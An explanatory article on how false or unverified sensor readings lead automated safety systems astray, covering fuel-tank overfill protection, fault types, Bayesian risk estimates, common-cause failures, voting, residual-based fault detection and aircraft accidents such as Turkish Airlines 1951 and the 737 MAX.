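# Unverified sensor readings and unsafe machine recommendations: how they arise and how operators should check them

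## How sensor readings become safety recommendations

Automated safety systems, such as cockpit warning computers, chemical plant alarms and AI models that advise control rooms, use sensor readings to work out what is happening in the physical world and what a person or machine should do. They have no other source of information about current conditions. If a reading is false and nothing contradicts it, the recommendation can be dangerous even when every later step is correct, and it will usually look as certain as a sound one.

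Engineers distinguish a reading, which is the value a sensor or other data source reports, from the true physical quantity. A reading is unverified if a person or system uses it without checking it against evidence that could show it to be false. Nobody can verify every reading, and most are accurate enough, but the wrong ones are hard to spot because many look normal.

### A tank under a level gauge

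A tank filling with petrol is a simple case because one quantity, the level, matters far more than the rest. The figures come from *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009), guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive. The tank is 20 m high, holds 10,000 m³ when full to the brim, and receives fuel at up to 1,200 m³ an hour. At that rate the level rises 4 cm a minute.

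A gauge measures the level and sends it to a screen in the control room, where an operator stops the delivery at the normal fill level. If the level keeps rising, the gauge's reading sets off an alarm. If it rises further, a separate sensor triggers a trip, which automatically closes the inlet valve. HSE calculates these heights from the brim down. The trip needs two minutes to stop the flow completely, and the operator who hears the alarm needs five. For a near-identical tank, HSE allows another five minutes for the ordinary end of a delivery, and the lowest height below uses the same allowance.

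| Level | Height | Time to overflow at full flow |
|---|---|---|
| Normal fill level | 19.52 m | 12 minutes |
| High-level alarm | 19.72 m | 7 minutes |
| Automatic trip | 19.92 m | 2 minutes |
| Brim | 20.00 m | none |

### From the liquid to the valve

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in a model of automation that engineers still use, separate four kinds of work that a machine can take over: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. The process at the fuel tank can be divided slightly more finely. A sensor measures the fuel level and sends a signal, and the system uses that signal to estimate the tank's state, judge whether there is a hazard, and recommend or take an action. Something can go wrong at every step. *Developing STPA Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025), a set of MIT teaching slides on a method of hazard analysis, maps the possible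 failures around a control loop, and most of them have an equivalent at the tank.

The physical quantity can behave in ways the designers did not allow for. If the pipeline company raises the flow above 1,200 m³ an hour, the reading stays correct but the operator has less than twelve minutes. The sensor may convert height into a signal inaccurately. The cables, converters and networks that carry the signal can delay it, lose it or deliver it under the wrong name.

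The control system uses the signals to build a state estimate, which includes how much fuel is in the tank, how much room is left and how many minutes remain until it is full. This calculation needs a model of the tank as well as a reading, and the model may be wrong. HSE lists miscalculated free space among the causes of overfilling, along with fuel going to the wrong tank. The system then makes a hazard judgement by comparing the estimate with a standard of danger, such as the alarm height, which someone may have set too high. Finally, the system makes a recommendation or takes an action, which can fail if an alarm sounds in an empty room or a valve jams half open.

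Analysts often work backward from an unsafe action to its causes. The method in *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) traces the action to the controller's incorrect model of the process, then to the incorrect feedback behind that model, and then to the sensor failure that caused the incorrect feedback.

Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026) explain in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* that, under the road-vehicle standard ISO 26262, a fault is an abnormal condition, an error is a discrepancy between a measured value and the correct one, and a failure is the end of an intended behaviour. Dirt in the gauge's mechanism is a fault, the resulting reading 50 cm too low is an error, and the control system no longer stopping the delivery is a failure. Possenti and colleagues sort the causes of false output from cameras, laser scanners and radars into hardware, environment, calibration,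 software and combinations of these. Environmental causes are difficult because a camera in perfect order still produces a misleading picture in fog, and a later inspection will find nothing to repair.

### Eight ways for a reading to be false

*Fault Matters* (2019), a paper on networked sensors, gives a sensor's reading as α + βx + η, where x is the true value, α is a constant offset, β is a gain factor and η is random noise. A perfect gauge has α = 0, β = 1 and no noise. If β is 0.97 and the gauge is otherwise perfect, it reads 6 cm low when a tank holds 2 m of fuel and 60 cm low when the tank is full at 20 m, so a check on a nearly empty tank would reveal little of the error. Readings can also be false in ways that the formula does not cover.

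- Bias, a constant error. The gauge reads 50 cm low, and the fuel reaches the brim while the screen shows 19.50 m, just short of the normal fill level.
- Drift, an error that grows slowly. A gauge that loses 1 cm a week seems fine from one day to the next and is about half a metre low after a year.
- A stuck value. The gauge jams at 15 m, and some two hours later the tank overflows with 15 m still on the screen.
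- A stale value. The sensor measured correctly, but the screen shows the level of ten minutes ago, and the fuel is now 40 cm higher.
- A sensor in the wrong place. A thermometer beside the inlet pipe gives the temperature of the arriving fuel rather than that of the tank.
- Conditions outside the sensor's range. A gauge whose scale ends at 19 m shows 19 m for every level above it.
- A wrong record or label. A technician crosses two cables, and the screen shows one tank's level under another tank's name.
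- Deliberate falsification. An intruder on the plant's network replays yesterday's level signal while the tank fills.

Aircraft sensors have the same problems. *Fault Detection and Classification of Aerospace Sensors* (2022) notes that the vanes that measure the direction of the oncoming air can stick or be disturbed by the atmosphere. Airspeed readings can also drift. *A scalable algorithm for identifying multiple sensor faults using disentangled RNNs* (2019) says calibration errors are probably the main source of bias and drift, and distinguishes permanent faults from intermittent and transient ones. Intermittent faults are hard for maintenance staff to diagnose because a gauge that sticks at night may move freely when a technician checks it in the morning.

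### Why a plausible reading need not be true

Some faults are obvious because the sensor shuts down and its readings stop. *Tureis* (2026), a paper on smart-home sensors, distinguishes these from faults in which the sensor keeps running but produces wrong data, and notes that a stuck value can lie within the normal operating range. Such a fault is silent, meaning that the reading is well formed and plausible and no error message appears.

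The gauge stuck at 15 m passes a routine range check because the value lies between the bottom and the top of the scale. The check shows that the tank could hold 15 m of fuel, but not whether it does now. Other facts might settle that. If the pipeline has delivered 1,200 m³ in the past hour and nobody has drawn any off, the level should have risen by 2.4 m, so an unchanged reading cannot be right. Some gauging systems can make this comparison. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, describes one in which the operator enters the intended movement and the software can raise an alarm when the level moves differently.

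That comparison would miss the gauge that reads 50 cm low, because its reading rises at the right speed. To catch a constant bias, operators need independent evidence, meaning information that does not pass through the sensors, channels or records that may be wrong. For example, they could lower a measuring tape into the tank by hand.

A silent fault also disables every alarm that uses the same reading. The COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield* reports that one frozen gauge disabled three alarms before the 2005 fuel-depot explosion in England.

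### Advice and authority

The harm a false reading can do depends partly on who or what has the authority to act on it. A recommendation leaves that authority with a person, who may accept or refuse the advice. PetroWiki, an online encyclopedia of petroleum engineering, reproduces a scale by Sheridan and Verplank that runs from a computer that suggests options to one that does everything alone. Between these are a computer that acts if the person approves and one that acts unless the person objects. If the operator is away from the desk, the system that needs approval does nothing, but the one that waits only for an objection goes ahead.

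The tank alarm is only advice, and the operator must decide how to respond. HSE divides that response into observing, diagnosing, planning and acting, all of which must be done while the process can still be recovered. HSE also warns analysts against assuming that the right response is obvious, since a new operator, or an experienced one who has never met this particular alarm, may need much longer. The trip acts faster and without the operator's approval, but it will close the valve as promptly on a false high reading as on a true one, whereas a person has a chance to notice that the reading makes no sense.

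HSE asks analysts to look for operators who have come to rely on an "assist" function to decide when to act. Although the function is formally only advisory, this reliance means it effectively determines when, for example, a valve closes.

### Rules, trained models and agents

A single rule can turn a state estimate into a hazard judgement, such as "if the level passes 19.92 m, close the valve". *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US cyber-security agency CISA and eight partner agencies, classes ladder logic, a traditional way of programming industrial controllers, as this kind of explicit algorithm. The category also includes a class of safety instrumented systems, the separate protective equipment that brings a plant to a safe state when some quantity passes a limit. Engineers can read such a rule and test it on either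 side of its threshold, so they can predict the wrong answer it will produce from a false reading.

A machine-learning model learns its behaviour from examples. Unlike a single threshold, it can handle many readings at once and pick up complicated relations between them, and plants use such models to spot early signs of equipment trouble. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report from the National Academies, the US scientific advisory body, describes the limits of these models. Their predictions are always approximate. Nobody should trust a model on inputs that its training data did not cover, and current methods have difficulty identifying those inputs. Engineers also cannot simply inspect the model's interior for gaps. A false reading can therefore do damage both by misstating actual conditions and by giving the model an input for which it had few training examples.

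Large language models take in and produce text, and agents built on them can also start actions. CISA places predictive models close to the machinery and language models mostly in the business network, where they may work on data exported from the plant. Each export adds a step between the sensor and the recommendation. A level of 15 m may reach a language model in a report that omits the time of measurement and any warning about the gauge. Developers also usually build randomness into a language model's output, so the same readings can lead to different advice.

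### Misses and false alarms

Errors in judging hazards are either misses, where a dangerous situation is judged safe, or false alarms, where a safe one is judged dangerous. A tank gauge that reads low leads to misses, and one that reads high leads to false alarms. Even when readings are accurate, designers trade one error against the other when they choose a threshold. HSE wants the normal fill level close enough to the alarm level to avoid wasting capacity, but far enough below it that thermal expansion or a surge in the liquid does not set off the alarm.

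Changing the alarm threshold does not protect against a stuck gauge. If the display is frozen at 15 m, an alarm set at 18 m will not sound, and neither will one set at 19.72 m.

CISA warns that false alarms can stop production needlessly, distract operators and lead to further human mistakes. An action meant to make the system safe can also be dangerous. For example, a valve that shuts too abruptly may send a pressure surge through the pipework and the flexible hoses between ship and shore, and HSE tells designers to prevent this.

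When a reading is doubtful, it is often better to proceed cautiously and gather more information than to believe the reading or ignore it. The National Academies give the example of a car whose vision system cannot identify an object 100 m ahead. The car should slow down and move closer, which may give it a clearer view. The tank's operator could likewise reduce the flow and measure the level by hand.

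### Layers of protection

Since any one judgement can be wrong, plants rely on several defences in series. HSE accepts something as a protection layer only if it is effective, auditable, and independent of the other layers and of the event that started the problem. To be effective, a layer must detect the danger, determine what to do and act in time. A level sensor and horn can therefore form a layer only together with an operator who hears the horn and a valve that the operator can close.

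In ordinary control, an operator follows the tank's gauge on a screen and uses the inlet valve to control filling. If that fails, the alarm and the trip give two more chances to stop the delivery, and if those fail too, a wall around the tank, called the bund, should hold the spilled fuel. The alarm uses the same gauge and the same operator as ordinary control, so under HSE's simplest method of analysis it does not count as a separate layer of protection. If the gauge jams, ordinary control and the alarm both fail. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one cause makes several supposedly separate sensors or checks fail together.

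A safety trip is protected from faults in the control system only if it has its own sensor, logic and means of stopping the flow. HSE's *Overfill of vapour recovery units* (2023) describes a petrol vapour recovery unit whose overfill protection depended on the ordinary control system and failed along with it. The emergency shutdown relied on the same system. IEC 61511, the international standard for such protective equipment, forbids control and protection from sharing a device if its failure could both create the danger and disable the protection, unless an analysis has shown that the overall risk is acceptable.

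HSE points out that a second person who works from the same information as the first will probably repeat the first person's mistake, and that the first may take less care knowing that a check will follow. A protective trip may go years without operating and stop working in that time with no outward sign, so HSE calls for regular proof tests of the whole system, from the detector at the liquid surface to the valve.

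### What the evidence can show

Several kinds of evidence help show how well such defences work against false readings. Given a description of the sensors and the process, mathematics can establish which false readings no calculation could detect. Accident investigations often explain in great detail how failures happen, but they start from disasters and so reveal little about how often the same equipment worked. Estimating failure rates requires service records from comparable operating conditions. HSE cautions that manufacturers' performance data may reflect idealised conditions, and that a component on a real tank can perform considerably worse. Experiments isolate causes. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (2026) tests forecasting software on the same history of readings with and without a simulated fault, and scores both forecasts against the same true outcome, so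 any added error must come from the fault. A limitation of this controlled design is that the scoring excludes cases in which a wrong output changes the process itself and, with it, the next readings.

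## What theory says about false readings and which can be detected

A gauge reading should change an operator's estimate of the danger, and probability theory gives the size of the change. The calculation uses Bayes' rule, which combines how likely the hazard was beforehand with how likely the reading is when the hazard is present:

P(hazard | reading) = P(reading | hazard) × P(hazard) ÷ P(reading)

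The vertical bar means "given", and P(reading) is the total probability of getting that reading, with the hazard or without it. The rule is exact, but the answer depends on having a complete list of the ways the reading could arise. A system that leaves a broken sensor off that list becomes overconfident.

### One gauge that may be stuck

Suppose that 1 delivery in 1,000 overfills the tank. The gauge always reads "normal" when the level is normal. During an overfilling, a healthy gauge wrongly reads "normal" 1 time in 1,000. An operator looks at the screen and finds "normal". If the calculation allows only for a healthy gauge, the probability that the tank is overfilling is

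(0.001 × 0.001) ÷ (0.001 × 0.001 + 0.999 × 1) ≈ 0.000001

or 1 in a million.

Now suppose that the gauge is stuck at "normal" 1% of the time, whatever the level. During an overfilling, a "normal" reading can come from a healthy gauge that misreads or from a stuck one, with a total probability of 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01099. Bayes' rule then gives

(0.001 × 0.01099) ÷ (0.001 × 0.01099 + 0.999 × 1) ≈ 0.000011

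or 11 in a million. The first calculation understated the risk elevenfold, although its arithmetic was correct and its figures for the healthy gauge were true.

Almost all of the extra risk comes from the possibility that the gauge is stuck. A stuck gauge gives no information, so the risk stays at 1 in 1,000, as it was before anyone looked. The gauge has a 1% chance of being stuck, and 1% of 1 in 1,000 is 10 in a million. Errors by a working gauge add another 1 in a million. A more accurate gauge could therefore remove at most one-eleventh of the risk, while a gauge that sticks half as often would remove nearly half. Whether 11 in a million is acceptable depends on how much harm an overflow and a needless stop would each do.

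A trained model can make the same mistake if its training data contained no readings from stuck gauges. Calibrating the model, which means adjusting its output probabilities to match observed frequencies, will not correct the error if the calibration data contain no such readings either.

The 1% in the example is close to the figure for real equipment. *Reliability Data for Safety Equipment* (Ottermo, Hauge and Håbrekke, 2021), a handbook from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, gives a rate of 1.9 dangerous undetected failures per million hours for level transmitters. Automatic self-checks miss these failures, so they are found only in a test or when the plant needs the sensor. They include missing signals, frozen signals, and readings more than about 5% from the true value. If staff test the gauge once a year, a fault lasts half a year on average before they find it, so the gauge has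 a hidden fault about 0.8% of the time (0.0000019 × 8,760 ÷ 2). Monthly tests would cut this to about 0.07% if each test found every fault. In the tank example, that would lower the risk after a "normal" reading from 11 in a million to about 1.7 in a million.

### When agreement adds little

An operator learns less than it seems from looking at the same gauge ten times, because a gauge that is stuck at the first look is still stuck at the tenth. The risk never falls below 10 in a million, however often the operator looks. A calculation that treats the ten readings as independent wrongly puts the risk near zero, because it multiplies the healthy gauge's error rate of 0.001 by itself ten times.

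*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) showed that further agreement between tests can even reduce confidence in the result. In its main example, a laboratory tests the clay of a Roman pot for a trace element found in British clay. For most pots, each test is wrong 30% of the time. But 1% of pots come from makers who added the element, half of them in Britain and half in Italy, and these pots test positive 90% of the time wherever they were made. After five positive tests in a row, the probability that the pot is British is about 95%. The paper's formula gives 90% after ten positives and 62% after twenty, because an ordinary British pot would very probably have produced some negative results by then.

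The same mathematics applies to witnesses at a police line-up. If the odds of guilt start even, and 1% of line-ups are so badly run that witnesses pick the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not, then no number of unanimous witnesses can raise the probability of guilt to 95%. Gunn and colleagues note that under ancient Jewish law, a defendant was acquitted if every judge found him guilty.

In the tank example, repeated "normal" readings do not raise the risk, since a healthy gauge on a safe tank gives them too. Operators can learn more from the exact figures on the screen. Suppose a healthy gauge's last digit changes between consecutive looks half the time. A healthy gauge would then have a 1 in 1,024 chance of showing no change over ten intervals, while a stuck gauge would never show any. After ten intervals without a change, the probability that the gauge is stuck rises from 1% to about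 91%, and the risk of overfilling climbs back to about 0.0009, nearly what it was before anyone looked.

All this assumes that a failed sensor carries no information. Gunn and colleagues found that if the sensor still responds weakly to the true quantity, confidence dips as the failure becomes apparent and then recovers as more readings come in.

### A second gauge

A second gauge on the same tank can lower the risk much further if its faults are independent of the first gauge's. The chance that one gauge reads "normal" during an overfilling is 0.01099, so the chance that both do is 0.01099², or about 0.00012. When both gauges read "normal", the risk of overfilling is about 0.12 in a million, roughly a ninetieth of the risk with one gauge.

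Now suppose that a tenth of the faults are common-cause faults, which jam both gauges together. Each gauge is still stuck 1% of the time, 0.1% from shared faults and 0.9% from its own. During an overfilling, the probability that a shared fault makes both gauges read "normal" is 0.001. Without a shared fault, each gauge still reads "normal" about 1% of the time (0.9% stuck and 0.1% misreading), so the probability that both do is about 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The total is about 0.0011.

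| Gauges | Chance that all read "normal" during an overfilling | Risk of overfilling after "normal" |
|---|---|---|
| One, ignoring faults | 0.001 | 1 in a million |
| One, stuck 1% of the time | 0.011 | 11 in a million |
| Two, independent faults | 0.00012 | 0.12 in a million |
| Two, a tenth of faults shared | 0.0011 | 1.1 in a million |

The second gauge now lowers the risk tenfold instead of ninetyfold, and shared faults account for about nine-tenths of the remaining risk. Better testing of each gauge separately would do little about these faults.

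Reliability engineers call the shared fraction the beta factor. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) estimated it in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* from about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. Of 54 dangerous undetected failures in level transmitters, 13 belonged to three common-cause events. That is 24%, but two other methods gave 13% and 18% from the same records. Hauge and colleagues settled on 15% for process transmitters, where designers had been assuming 6%. The 2021 SINTEF handbook uses 10% for level transmitters. The second gauge in the tank example lowers the risk about fifteenfold if the beta factor is 6%, but only about sevenfold if it is 15%.

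Many of the shared causes were ordinary mistakes. Staff had set the measuring range backwards on three pressure transmitters. Incorrect calibration, together with confusion about how the instruments measured, disabled five more. Three others, installed near one another, had clogged tubing. Level transmitters often drifted because the liquid's density changed, which can cause simultaneous errors in every gauge that relies on an assumed density.

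Gauges that work on different principles are less likely to fail together, since dirt that jams a float may not affect a radar. They can still fail together if they share a technician, a power supply or a reference standard. Possenti and colleagues point out that software for combining cameras, laser scanners and radars is often built on the assumption that their faults are independent. A calibration fault can shift the measured position of objects while each sensor still appears to work normally.

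### Voting

If one gauge reads 15 m and the other 19.6 m, at least one must be wrong, although the readings alone do not show which. Suppose that each gauge also reads "high" by mistake in 1 of 1,000 normal deliveries and that all faults are independent. The gauges then disagree in about 2.2% of overfillings and 0.2% of normal deliveries. By Bayes' rule, the probability of overfilling after a disagreement is about 1 in 90. Most disagreements are therefore false alarms, but the risk of overfilling is about a thousand times higher than after a single "normal" reading.

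With three gauges, a system can use a two-out-of-three arrangement, in which the trip closes the inlet valve when a majority of the gauges read "high". One stuck gauge then cannot block the trip, and one false "high" cannot cause it. In a one-out-of-two arrangement, either gauge can close the valve, so a single false "high" stops the delivery.

Ottermo and colleagues adjust the beta factor for each arrangement, multiplying it by 1 for one-out-of-two, by 2 for two-out-of-three and by 0.5 for one-out-of-three. The factor is highest for two-out-of-three because a shared fault in any two gauges defeats the majority. Applied to the tank, with a tenth of faults shared, these factors give roughly the following chances of missing an overfilling:

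| The valve closes when "high" appears on | Missed through shared faults | Missed through separate faults | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either of two gauges | 0.0010 | 0.0001 | 0.0011 |
| Two of three gauges | 0.0020 | 0.0003 | 0.0023 |
| Any of three gauges | 0.0005 | 0.000001 | 0.0005 |

Adding a third gauge and requiring a majority vote therefore roughly doubles the misses compared with two gauges that can each trigger a stop alone, but it protects against needless stops.

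Majority voting works only if most of the sensors are right. If the same dirt jams two gauges at 15 m while the third correctly reads 19.6 m, the two wrong gauges outvote the right one. If the system also reports the gauge that differs as faulty, a technician would go to repair the only working gauge.

### Checking readings against a process model

Checking a tank's level against the fuel delivered is one case of a general method that uses physical laws connecting different readings, so it needs no duplicate sensors. Suppose petrol arrives through a main pipe at 1,200 m³ an hour and splits into two branches, 700 to tank A and 500 to tank B. Each pipe has a meter. If nothing leaks, the flow in the main pipe equals the sum of the flows in the branches, so a model can predict the main meter's reading by adding the two branch readings. The difference between a reading and its predicted value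 is called the residual. If the meter for tank B reads 460 instead of 500, the residual is 1,200 − (700 + 460) = 40 m³ an hour.

Small residuals are weak evidence of a faulty meter, since every meter has some random error. If that error has a standard deviation of 5 m³ an hour in each meter and is independent between meters, the residual has a standard deviation of 5 × √3, or about 8.7. A residual of 40 is therefore very unlikely to come from random error alone.

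The chi-square test extends this check to any number of sensors. Let z be the list of m readings and x the list of n unknown quantities that make up the state of the process. The measurement matrix H converts a state into the readings that perfect sensors would give, so z = Hx + e, where e is random error. The computer finds the state estimate x̂ that fits the readings best, with more weight on the more precise sensors. It then calculates the residuals r = z − Hx̂, divides each by the standard deviation σ of its sensor, and adds up the squares:

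J = (r₁/σ₁)² + (r₂/σ₂)² + … + (rₘ/σₘ)²

If there is no fault and the random errors are normally distributed, J follows a chi-square distribution with m − n degrees of freedom. An alarm goes off when J exceeds a threshold chosen to give an acceptable rate of false alarms. Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection*, describe this as the most widely used test for bad data in power grids.

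The example has three readings and two unknown flows, which leaves one degree of freedom. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the threshold is therefore 3.84. The best fit spreads the discrepancy of 40 evenly, 13.3 to each meter, so J = 3 × (13.3/5)² ≈ 21, far above the threshold. Because of the fault, the fit also moves the estimates for the two healthy meters 13.3 away from their correct readings.

For smaller faults, reducing false alarms means missing more faults. *Distributed Algorithms for Filtering, Estimation, and Fault Detection over Cyber-Physical-Systems* (2026), a tutorial and survey, explains that a fault moves the centre of the residual's distribution away from zero, so the faulty and fault-free distributions overlap when the fault is small. With the threshold of 3.84, a bias of 20 m³ an hour sets off the alarm in about 64% of checks, but a system that checks once a minute also produces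 about 72 false alarms a day. Raising the threshold to three standard deviations of the residual cuts the false alarms to about four a day, but the system then detects the bias in only 24% of checks.

A large J shows that something is wrong, but not what. In the example, a residual of 40 could mean that the main meter reads 40 too high, that either branch meter reads 40 too low, or that 40 m³ of petrol an hour is leaking out between the meters. Bagajewicz, in *Data Reconciliation and Instrumentation Upgrade*, calls such sets of errors equivalent, because each fits the balance equally well and no calculation on those readings can distinguish them. In one of his examples, a process unit has an inlet meter reading 100 and an outlet meter reading 95. The true cause is a leak of 5, but the fault-finding method identifies the inlet meter as faulty. Bagajewicz notes that commercial software allowed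 only for faulty meters and eliminated the suspect measurement. Eliminating a correct reading in this way can hide a real leak.

### Errors that fit the model

Some false readings produce no unusual residual. Suppose a technician calibrates all three flow meters against the same faulty standard, and each now reads 5% low. They show 1,140, 665 and 475. The readings balance exactly, since 665 + 475 = 1,140, but the tanks are receiving 60 m³ an hour more than the branch meters show.

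The general condition is short. Let a be the list of errors in the readings. If a = Hc for some list of numbers c, the errors are exactly what the sensors would show if the state had really changed by c. The best-fitting estimate moves from x̂ to x̂ + c, and the residuals become

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

which is what they were before. In the example, c is −35 for the flow to tank A and −25 for the flow to tank B. J does not change, so lowering the alarm threshold would not help, and neither would a more elaborate statistical test on the same residuals.

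An additional sensor helps reveal an error if the error does not affect that sensor. Tank A has a floor area of 500 m², so its flow meter reading implies that the level should rise by 1.33 m an hour. A correct level gauge shows a rise of 1.40 m an hour, and the difference is easy to see after a few hours. Each reading that operators can trust forces one entry in a to be zero, which rules out some values of c. If the trusted readings alone determine the whole state, they rule out every value of c except zero, and no consistent error can remain hidden. In the three-meter example, any two trusted meters are enough. Defenders can use this to decide which sensors to protect, calibrate separately or check by hand, rather than protecting them all equally.

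Much of the research on this limit concerns power grids, where a control centre estimates voltages across the network from measurements at many points, which an intruder might alter in transit. *Topology-Transferable Detection of Deep-Learning False Data Injection Attacks Through Residual-Energy Separation* (Liu, Wu and Liu, 2026) credits a 2011 paper by Liu, Ning and Reiter with showing that an attacker who knows the measurement equations can alter the data without changing the residual. Many researchers then turned to detectors that learn attack patterns from data.

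Xiao and Weng argue that machine-learning detectors do not necessarily avoid the problem. The equations of an alternating-current grid are not linear, so the physically possible sets of readings form a curved surface. A residual measures how far the readings are from that surface. An error that moves the readings along the surface, or keeps them close to it, passes the test whatever its cause. Neural networks that reconstruct the readings and raise an alarm when the reconstruction is poor have the same weakness, because they also measure whether the readings are consistent with one another. Xiao and Weng conclude that grids need additional defences that do not depend on this consistency. *A Transformer-Based Mixture-of-Experts Framework for False Data Injection Attack Detection and Localization* (2026) describes the same weakness in a test that uses only the largest residual.

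Liu and colleagues found that some false data escape the standard test because they fit the model too well, and the test looks only for a J that is too large. They studied false data from neural networks trained to reproduce a grid's past readings, which tend to smooth away the random error that real sensors have. On a standard test grid with 14 nodes, J was usually near 41 in normal operation and near 8 with the false data. Both values are below the alarm threshold of 56.9, so the standard test caught almost none of the attacks. A test that also raised an alarm when J was too small scored about 0.97 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both misses and false alarms, while the standard test scored 0.003. The false data caused a median error of about 16% in the estimated flow on the most affected power line.

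That score depends on the sensors' random errors being independent. When Liu and colleagues made the errors correlated, F1 fell to about 0.64. The two-sided test still cannot detect an error of the form Hc added to genuine readings, because such an error leaves J unchanged.

### Fault rates and unforeseen faults

The rate of stuck gauges and the share of common-cause faults cannot be derived from theory, and service records give widely varying figures for both. In the records behind the SINTEF handbook, the rate of dangerous undetected failures in level transmitters ranged from 1.1 per million hours at one facility to 5.3 at another. With yearly tests, a transmitter would have a hidden fault 0.5% of the time at the lower rate and 2.3% of the time at the higher one. The average rate had more than doubled since the 2013 edition, which Ottermo and colleagues attribute mainly to better data and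 to the difficulty of measuring level in complex applications. Manufacturers' figures tend to leave out mistakes in installation and operation.

Shared faults are harder to count because they are rare and staff do not always recognise them. Hauge and colleagues found many sets of failures that plants had never recorded as having a common cause. Estimates of the beta factor for shutdown valves ranged from 5% to 40% across installations.

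As equipment becomes safer, there are fewer failures from which to estimate risk. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model*, report that common-cause events recorded at US nuclear plants fell from 32.8 a year in 1997–2001 to 3.3 a year in 2017–2020. They expect estimation to become increasingly difficult as a result. Pooling different types of equipment would provide more data, but they prefer to estimate pumps, valves and strainers separately because these differ so much. Idaho National Laboratory is still studying whether operating records can supply usable figures for digital control systems.

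A calculation also covers only the faults someone thought to include. The tank example allows for a gauge stuck at "normal" but not for crossed cables or a screen showing old data. Lists of faults from other plants are of limited help, since Hauge and colleagues generally did not find the same common-cause event at more than one facility. Omitting a fault matters most when the calculated risk is very low. With two independent gauges, the tank's calculated risk was 0.12 in a million. One omitted fault that makes both gauges read "normal" in 1 of 10,000 deliveries would nearly double that risk.

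## Aircraft accidents in which automation acted on false readings

Airliners carry two or three of each important sensor, so a single false reading usually does no harm. In some accidents, however, investigators found that the automation had used only one sensor although another was working. In others it had compared several, but the designers had not foreseen the kind of fault that occurred.

Most of these accidents involve the angle of attack, which is the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. Lift grows with this angle up to a limit, beyond which the airflow separates from the wing and the aircraft stalls. Pilots recover by lowering the nose and adding power. Small vanes on the fuselage measure the angle, and many modern airliners lower the nose automatically when the reading is too high. This prevents stalls, but a false high reading can cause the system to point the aircraft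 towards the ground when it isn't close to stalling.

### Turkish Airlines 1951 and the left altimeter

On 25 February 2009, a Boeing 737-800 with 135 people on board crashed while approaching Amsterdam. The Dutch Safety Board's report, *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol Airport, 25 February 2009* (2010), traces the accident to one of the aircraft's two radio altimeters, which measure height above the ground. The left altimeter read −8 feet when the aircraft was at about 2,000 feet, while the right one was correct. The autothrottle, which controls engine power, used the left altimeter's reading and would switch to the right one only if the left system detected an error in itself. It detected none, so the autothrottle kept using the false reading.

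In the last moments of a landing, normally below 27 feet, the autothrottle enters a mode that closes the throttles and holds them closed. The false height and the extended flaps met the conditions for this mode, so the engines went to idle. Meanwhile the autopilot, which used the altimeter that was reading correctly, kept raising the nose to hold the aircraft on its descent path as the speed fell.

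The pilots knew that the left altimeter was faulty, but not that it controlled the throttles. *Report of the Flight Crew Human Factors Investigation* (Dekker, 2009), a study for the Board, explains why they probably felt safe. They had engaged the right-hand autopilot, which had its own altimeter, and Boeing's manuals and training suggested that this was enough. The display showed "RETARD", which also appears during an ordinary descent. Air traffic control had brought the aircraft in close to the runway and above the usual path, so the pilots wanted to slow down and descend, and for about 70 seconds idle power had the effect they expected.

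The speed fell below the selected 144 knots at 750 feet, while the crew were finishing the landing checklist. At 126 knots the frame of the speed indicator changed colour and began to flash. At 460 feet the control column shook, which is the last warning before a stall. The first officer immediately pushed the column and the throttles forward. The captain then took over, which probably interrupted him, and the autothrottle pulled the throttles back to idle. The crew had the throttles fully forward nine seconds after the warning began, but the aircraft had already stalled, with about 350 feet of height left. Nine people died, including all three pilots, and 120 were injured.

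The Board accepts that the crew could not have known what the altimeter fault would do, but it attributes the crash partly to their poor monitoring of the speed and wrong response to the stall warning. Applying full power and lowering the nose at the first stall warning would have kept the aircraft flying. The Board also says the pilots should have abandoned the landing at 1,000 feet because they had not completed their preparations. Dekker found no persuasive evidence that the crew had rushed the approach or stopped working together. The pilots had to notice that the speed had not stopped falling, and research shows that people find it hard to notice when something fails to happen. The Board and Dekker agree on most of the facts. The crew could have recovered, but doing so required a kind of attention that even experienced crews cannot always maintain.

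Boeing had considered the same fault in 2004, after negative height readings set off the landing mode on two flights, at 2,100 and 1,200 feet. It concluded that pilots would have enough warning to recover. The Board thought Boeing could reasonably have recognised the danger. A *New York Times* investigation carried by the NZ Herald reported that the Board had nonetheless left out or played down criticism of Boeing after an American team that included Boeing and federal officials objected. The Board published Dekker's study only in 2020, a day after that investigation appeared, according to *A Decade Later, Dutch Officials Publish a Study Critical of Boeing*.

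Dekker notes that the autothrottle on 737s of this generation from before 2005 did not compare the two altimeters. After the crash, Boeing advised pilots to watch the automation more closely and intervene earlier. Dekker thought this left the aircraft just as exposed to a single fault. US regulators later ordered airlines to replace or reprogram the affected autothrottle computers.

### Lion Air 610, Ethiopian 302 and a single vane

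The 737 MAX, a later version of the same aircraft, had two angle-of-attack vanes, but its Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) used only one of them on any flight. Boeing added MCAS to make the aircraft handle like earlier 737s at high angles of attack. If the reading was too high while the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up, MCAS turned the horizontal stabiliser, the large surface at the tail, to push the nose down for up to about nine seconds. Pilots could interrupt it with the trim switches on the control wheel, but it acted again five seconds after they released the switches if the reading was still high, so a faulty vane could trigger it repeatedly.

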